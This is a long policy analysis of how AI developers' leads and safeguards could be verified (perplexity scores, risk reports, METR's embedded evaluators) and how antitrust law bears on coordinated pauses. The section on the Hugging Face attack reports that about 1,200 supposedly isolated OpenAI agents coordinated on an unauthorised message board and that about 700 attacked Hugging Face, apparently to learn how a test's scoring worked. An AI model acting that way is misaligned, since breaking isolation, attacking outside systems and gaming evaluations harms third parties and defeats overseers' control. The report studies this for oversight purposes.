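The test data is harder to standardise. OpenAI's figures come from a sample of its own internal code that it keeps out of training. Its models may still have learned from similar OpenAI code, so a rival's model could do worse on this sample even if it were just as good in general. An assessor could avoid this problem by testing every company's model on a fresh private sample, but that would require access to each company's unreleased models.

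Pachocki's second difficulty is that the measure misses improvements made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A lead clause based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

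The same difference in scores could also mean a trivial lead or a very large one, depending on how close the scores are to the lowest possible score. Nobody knows that minimum, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. If it were 0.60, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.78 would remove a tenth of the avoidable error, while one from 0.64 to 0.62 would remove half of it.

Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. Pachocki concedes that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which level, so a limit at 0.70 might take effect just after a dangerous ability has appeared.

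Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the published curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

Pachocki would mainly use the measure to set a common limit, which developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. The milestone for lifting it could be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A common limit is easier to apply than a lead clause, because an assessor compares each model with a fixed number instead of with its rivals. But Pachocki proposes no number or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he doesn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

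Mowshowitz wants Anthropic, Google and others to publish their scores even if nobody can compare them across companies at first. One company's scores over time would help to enforce a speed limit by showing whether that company was speeding up, but they could not show who was ahead.

### Company reports and their reviewers

There is no single scale for measuring safeguards. Evidence about them comes mainly from the developers, and its value depends on who can check it and how soon.

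Anthropic's risk reports come out every three to six months and cover its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a rival relying on the latest report may have seven-month-old information. The company partly fills this gap by promising a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public.

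Anthropic writes these reports itself and may remove sensitive material, but it must disclose that it has done so. It must also share the full version with at least 200 employees, any of whom can object if the public version is misleading. These safeguards help prevent concealment, but the employees are not independent of Anthropic.

Outside reviewers are more independent. Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days of receiving a report, including whether they agree with the report's reasoning and redactions. It wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, which excludes a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on further work for AI companies. However, reviewers may not disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, which a rival would want when estimating Anthropic's lead.

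Outside testers examine the models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested Fable 5.2 before its release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Such tests can show whether a model's filters resist attack, but they show much less about whether a spy could steal its weights or whether the company monitors its own agents properly.

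### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are supposed to see the work that a company's reports describe. Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would admit them, and has called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pace AI. He wants them to check training processes as well as finished models, report incidents, and confirm that the company follows its own safety practices. OpenAI has also promised to admit them.

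Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on October 15. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

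Anthropic and METR had to negotiate what METR could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on its access. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question these without revealing the redacted material.

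Accounts differ on how Anthropic restricts customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA reports that all three are off limits to METR, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says that Anthropic may remove them from what METR publishes. The difference matters because METR's conclusions can take the architecture into account only if METR can see it, even if it can't publish the details.

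Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

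| Source | What the assessor can see | Who chooses the assessor | How often | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Everything, but Anthropic assesses itself | Nobody | Every three to six months | A report with disclosed redactions |
| External review of those reports | Nearly the full report | Anthropic, with its Trust's approval | When the policy requires it or the Trust asks | The reviewer's findings without confidential details |
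| METR inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | Anthropic | Continuously | METR's findings, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio's current review | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic | Project by project | Whatever Anthropic approves |

Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access better than its authority, because METR is inside Anthropic by invitation. Bank supervisors work for a regulator that can compel a bank to cooperate and can compare several banks by the same standard.

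The number of people is another difference. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". With an employee's access, they also have as much to read as an employee does. Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades.

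As an invented example, suppose Anthropic runs 400 research projects, four of which have a serious safety flaw, and METR has time to study 20 closely. If METR chose the 20 at random, it would have about a 19 percent chance of including a flawed one. Employees who already suspect a problem could improve these odds considerably by telling METR where to look, so private interviews may help more than access to another database.

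### Audits and legal duties

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Either an arrangement like METR's or one like SecureBio's could fulfill this pledge, but the two would give rivals very different amounts of evidence. Before treating an audit as proof of strong safeguards, an adjudicator would need to know what the auditor saw and whether the company could stop the auditor from publishing.

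Some disclosures are required by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also enacted a frontier safety law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

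These laws apply even to companies that have promised nothing, as long as they do business where the laws are in force. But much of the most useful information goes only to officials. From 2027, California must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year of the incidents reported to it. A developer could learn from it that serious incidents had become more common, but not which rival had them.

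Counting publicly known incidents would be a misleading way to compare companies' safety. Suppose two companies each have ten serious incidents a year. One monitors its systems well and reports the eight it notices, while the other notices and reports only two. The careful company would appear four times as dangerous as the careless one. Incident reports are therefore more useful for studying how a company found and handled a problem than for ranking companies by number of problems.

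### What METR learned from the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills. METR's investigation, published on August 26, shows what outsiders can learn when a company gives them its records. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

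The messages let METR reconstruct in detail how the agents behaved and cooperated, but the agents' purpose was harder to establish. METR thought they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. METR inferred this from what the agents wrote, and an agent's stated reasons may differ from whatever in its training produced the behaviour.

An incident can be investigated only if someone notices it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's internal systems, outsiders might have heard about it much later or not at all. A study of one attack also can't establish that the company's other safeguards are sound, and the separate pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found that some were not.

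METR published its findings about six weeks after the attack. That is quick for an investigation, but almost as long as the 1.6-month gap between the two leading models in September. If a developer waited for such findings before deciding whether a rival was careful, the companies' ranking might have changed by then.

### Telling one company about another

Anthropic's matching clause depends on other companies' safeguards, so METR's work inside Anthropic can't activate it. That work mainly helps rivals judge Anthropic. For the clause to work, rivals must either admit evaluators too or provide what Anthropic's policy calls "legible demonstrations" that they take safety seriously. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* complained of the same lack of information from a rival's perspective.

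The simplest way to tell one company about another is to publish. Once METR publishes a judgement on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can read it, just as rivals can read OpenAI's perplexity figures. But publication leaves out confidential facts, which often determine who is ahead. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, strongly suspects that METR's private report on Anthropic contains similar perplexity scores, though he has no inside information. If he is right, METR already has one half of a comparison that it cannot publish.

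An assessor with access to several companies could use their confidential information to reach a conclusion and publish only the conclusion. For a lead clause, the assessor might answer one agreed question, such as "Is any competitor within three months of the leader?", and announce the answer to everyone at once.

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something about the size of a lead. If the lead could be anywhere from zero to 16 months, four well-chosen yes-or-no questions would narrow it down to a single month. To limit what they reveal, the companies would have to agree on one question and fixed dates for asking it. Depending on the answer, a leader with a duty to delay would slow down, while rivals that learned they were more than three months behind might hurry to catch up.

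A matching clause needs a common standard as well as a common assessor. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment. It recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether each argument is good enough. Until then, Anthropic could reject a rival's argument that the rival's own reviewers had accepted, and so avoid a duty to match it.

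In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five sponsors of the three state laws ask all frontier companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. The companies would negotiate the terms jointly, and third parties would be able to verify them. The framework could specify the assessor, the tests and the facts that the assessor may share, but the legislators leave these details to the companies. They do not regard the framework as a replacement for government action.

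A framework among American companies would still leave out Chinese developers. None of the six signatories of the White House Accord is Chinese, and Alibaba released a new model, Qwen4-Max, on November 16. If a Chinese developer came close to building a highly capable model, Anthropic's matching clause would require strong evidence about that developer's safeguards too. Outsiders could test whatever the developer released, but they would have little evidence about how it protected its weights or monitored its own agents unless it let an evaluator in.

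## Whether rivals may agree to pause, and who can hold them to it

Even if assessors could check every rival perfectly, a company's lawyers might advise it not to join a pause. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to produce less.

### Why a joint pause looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would forbid many ordinary contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, whatever the reasons for them. Lawyers call these illegal per se, and they include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or limit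 output.

If a town's three bakeries agree to bake a third less bread, the price of bread rises. AI companies that agree to stop training or releasing models also reduce supply, even if they never discuss prices. For example, a customer who would have had a better model in March gets it in September.

The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that it ordinarily condemns limits on output "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". It still applied the rule of reason to the NCAA, because college football cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules. The NCAA lost even under that standard. Companies defending a pause would similarly need to argue that they can't make AI safe without some agreement.

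Holland & Knight expects the choice between the two tests to decide the case, and thinks the agreement's wording could influence that choice. A court would view a promise to slow down together differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own schedule.

### Three designs for a pause

Felstead applies this law to three versions of coordinated pausing, the scheme in which other developers stop work on similar models when one developer's model fails a safety test.

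- **Separate voluntary pauses.** These carry little risk, because section 1 requires an agreement.
- **A formal agreement.** A court could treat this as a plain limit on output and condemn it outright.
- **Separate contracts with a shared auditor.** These are easier to defend, but when one company's model fails, its competitors must still stop work on theirs.

The features that make a pause work also help to prove that the companies agreed on one:

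| Feature | Why the pause needs it | What a plaintiff could use it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody stops if the others may resume the next day | The companies agreed to limit output |
| Notification | Each company must know when to stop | They coordinated the timing |
| Verification | Cheating would otherwise be easy | They policed each other |
| Penalties | A company may gain by leaving early | They expected each other to comply |

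A price-fixing cartel needs the same four things. The voluntary design is therefore the safest in court and the least likely to hold.

The auditor is a further difficulty, because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether its competitors' models pass. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* makes this point about the safety tests the leading companies already share.

Losing a case would be expensive, because successful private plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose 30 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a six-month pause made their subscriptions worth 10 percent less. They would have lost $360 million and could claim $1.08 billion. A company worth a trillion dollars could afford that, but its executives may worry more about the criminal penalties, which include up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors usually reserve these for blatant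 cartels. Felstead thinks the prospect of years of litigation would discourage even cooperation that a court might eventually allow.

### The safety defence

The obvious defence is that the pause prevents a disaster, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from competing on price for projects. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

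This is a serious obstacle, because the usual argument for a joint pause is that competition makes AI companies careless. Even under the rule of reason, a court weighs effects on competition and does not automatically count lives saved.

Felstead gives reasons why a court might treat an AI pause more leniently than the engineers' rule. The possible harm is catastrophic, and most of it would fall on people who never bought anything from the companies. An engineer's client can ask about safety before signing a contract, but a stranger harmed by an escaped AI system never gets that chance. The engineers' rule also covered every project, safe or not, whereas a pause could be limited to models that had failed a test and others like them.

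David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, tries to present safety as the kind of benefit that courts recognise. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Suppose, as an invented example, that an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that shuts the industry down for five years, an expected loss of six months of output. If a two-month pause halved that risk, the industry would lose two months of output to avoid an expected loss of three.

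Lawrence also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which companies may limit competition where a legitimate joint project reasonably requires it. For example, two companies jointly investigating a dangerous fault might agree not to release models with that fault until they understand it. An open-ended promise to develop AI more slowly would be much harder to justify this way. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies have made their position harder to defend by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated delayed releases as a consequence.

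### Public promises without a contract

Competitors can make an illegal agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them and asked them to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court held that distributors who knew of the common plan and took part in it could be guilty of conspiracy, even without a prior agreement. But under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint cannot rest on similar behaviour alone and must include facts that suggest an agreement.

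Four subscribers to AI services are trying to apply this law to Amodei's September essay. On September 18 they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California on behalf of paying customers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies largely coordinated on September 12, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the engineers' case.

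The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow but object that the plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They say the coordination began with a statement in July, apparently the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. If so, the petition is weak evidence, since individuals signed it and it asked the government to act. Antitrust law generally protects competitors who lobby together, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for regulation.

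The September statements are also weak evidence of an agreement. Altman promised only embedded evaluators, and Musk expected research to continue. Google and the others kept releasing models that autumn. An agreement can be illegal even if nobody keeps it, but subscribers have to show that it harmed them, which is difficult if the companies kept releasing better models.

A clearer "I will if you will" statement would be riskier. The chief executive of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, offered on a public call with analysts to end a price war if the company's main rival did too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, treated this as an illegal invitation to collude, whether or not the rival accepted. Valassis settled the case in 2006, so no court tested the FTC's theory.

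Anthropic's June offer to slow down or pause if others verifiably did so takes a similar form. The company can say that the offer concerned safety, named no date and recommended wider discussion with governments. But if OpenAI stopped in response and Anthropic then stopped too, a plaintiff would call that an offer and an acceptance. A date, a list of participants and a way to check on them would make the offer more credible to OpenAI, but they would also make it more useful to the plaintiff as evidence.

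The lead and matching clauses in Anthropic's policy should be legally safer because, although they depend on facts about rivals, they require no agreement from them, and Anthropic alone decides whether they apply. Companies also have a better defence if they pause for reasons that would hold whatever their rivals did. OpenAI and Anthropic could claim such reasons for their pauses after the break-ins of 2026.

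### Guidance from the enforcers

The Justice Department and the FTC could describe which kinds of cooperation they would not challenge. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened a joint inquiry into a replacement in February 2026. The comment period closed in May, but AI Central reported in July that they had not issued one. Several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, proposed a market-share threshold of 25 percent for research collaborations. That threshold could easily exclude the leading AI companies, whose participation in a pause matters most.

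In September, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the department was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance for AI. He offered to meet any frontier company, but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The existing guidance, from 2014, reassures companies sharing technical information about threats. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, it is a useful model for sharing news of AI vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for agreements about release dates or the pace of development.

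A company can also ask the department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a particular plan. This would suit a narrow arrangement with a shared auditor. But guidance and letters limit only the agencies that issue them. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, though judges may find the documents persuasive. Customers brought the September lawsuit, so a favorable letter from the department would not have prevented it.

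Companies disagree about how much protection they need. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". These positions are compatible if OpenAI means sharing safety information and Amodei also has limits on development in mind. Miller likewise thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

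### An exemption or a legal duty

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is suspicious of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objects to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules, in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Congress could partly address these objections by exempting only pauses that a public agency approves, that have a fixed end date, and that don't restrict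 companies far behind the frontier.

The most concrete proposal, from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, is much narrower. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* also places the Banks-Schiff text in that bill. Congress was still negotiating the bill's final contents at the start of December. The exemption would let one company warn others that its model had failed a test, but it would not let them agree to stop work in response.

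Felstead considers a legal duty to pause the cleanest solution. If a statute requires every developer to stop at a certain threshold, they can all stop without conspiring, because each is obeying the law.

Official encouragement does not have the same effect, so the five state legislators who called for a jointly negotiated pacing framework in September cannot protect companies that act on the proposal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known of and approved their efforts to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval would not have made the scheme lawful.

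The bills before Congress would solve only part of the problem. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development, with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. Either power could stop a model that was dangerous enough, but neither would clearly make competitors stop work on similar models that were not yet that dangerous, which coordinated pausing requires.

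*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author has not yet accepted the changes.

### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect a pause in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". It also covers informal coordination, and the European Commission can fine violators up to 10 percent of their worldwide annual revenue.

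The treaty does allow a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. A short pause to repair a shared fault might qualify. A year-long halt by every leading developer would be less likely to meet the last two conditions, although the companies would still compete through the models they had already released.

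In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million (about $1 billion) for limiting technical development. They had cooperated on equipment for cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The case shows that companies can break competition law without agreeing on prices, but it doesn't show that a pause would be illegal, because the carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier, while a pause is supposed to make AI safer.

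Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the American antitrust division, warns in Clubic's article that an agreement not to adopt safety measures could lead to accusations of fixing quality. A shared safety standard should therefore be a minimum that any company may exceed.

### Who can enforce a promise

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they have. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Even 100 violations would cost a company worth $1.5 trillion less than 0.01 percent of its value. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, proposed penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

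A company can also keep a promise outside the document that the law covers, as OpenAI does with parts of its Preparedness Framework. Federal law may change the state rules too. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's revised version would override only weaker state laws.

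Consumer-protection law prohibits companies from deceiving customers, and the FTC has used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. The FTC could make a similar case against a company that advertised a pause and secretly kept training. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their choices. This would be easier to show for a specific statement such as "we have stopped training" than for "we expect that we would slow down".

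Securities law now applies to Anthropic's statements to its shareholders. Investors can sue over false statements that cost them money, and companies have less protection for forecasts made in an initial public offering than for later ones. But a company that breaks its promise to pause may make more money, leaving its shareholders with no loss to claim. They would have a better case if the company secretly kept working and this caused an accident that lowered the share price. The law punishes companies for misleading investors, so Anthropic could generally avoid liability by announcing that it had changed its mind.

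Voluntary pledges may still influence prosecutors. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the Justice Department cited the White House Accord in a December 3 memo and told companies to maintain rigorous internal controls. Breaking the accord is not a crime, but prosecutors could ask a company accused of an offence why it lacked the controls it had pledged.

### Boards, trusts and contracts

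Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public mission and the interests of people it affects. This helps protect directors who choose an expensive pause, but it rarely forces them to choose one, because courts defer to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce this balance. In a listed company, owning $2 million worth of shares is enough.

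The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct influence because Anthropic designed it to choose a majority of the board. It can also advise against weakening the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it cannot veto the change.

Unlike most public announcements, a contract gives someone outside the company a right to enforce the promise. But a contract between rivals raises the antitrust problem again. If one company resumes training early and the other sues, the first can argue that the agreement was illegal and therefore unenforceable. European law automatically voids prohibited agreements.

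A developer could instead sign a contract with an independent charity, promising to pay it a large sum if the developer starts a forbidden training run before a certain date. If breaking the promise is worth $10 billion and an assessor has an 80 percent chance of catching it, the payment must exceed $12.5 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. The contract could release the developer if the assessor found that a rival had started such a run. A contract that one developer adopted alone would carry much less antitrust risk, but if several competitors coordinated matching contracts, they would effectively recreate the shared-auditor design and its antitrust risk.

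### How easily each promise can change

| Form of promise | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Essay or public statement | The company or executive, at any time | Usually nobody, unless it misleads customers or investors |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The board, after consulting the Trust; the new text may take effect on publication | Nobody directly |
| Framework under California's law | The company, which must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days | The state attorney general |
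| Corporate charter | The board and shareholders | Mainly shareholders |
| Contract with an outsider | Both parties together | The other party |
| Statute | The legislature | A regulator or prosecutor |

California's law holds a company to whichever framework is in force, but it lets the company replace a strict framework with a weaker one if it publishes and explains the change. Even a contract with an outside party offers limited protection if that party depends on the company for money and will agree to any amendment.

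A company could promise to publish any weakening of its pause commitment 90 days before the change takes effect, giving a rival that had paused because of the commitment time to prepare to resume. The board could repeal an ordinary rule of this kind along with the commitment, so the delay would be more secure in a contract or the corporate charter.
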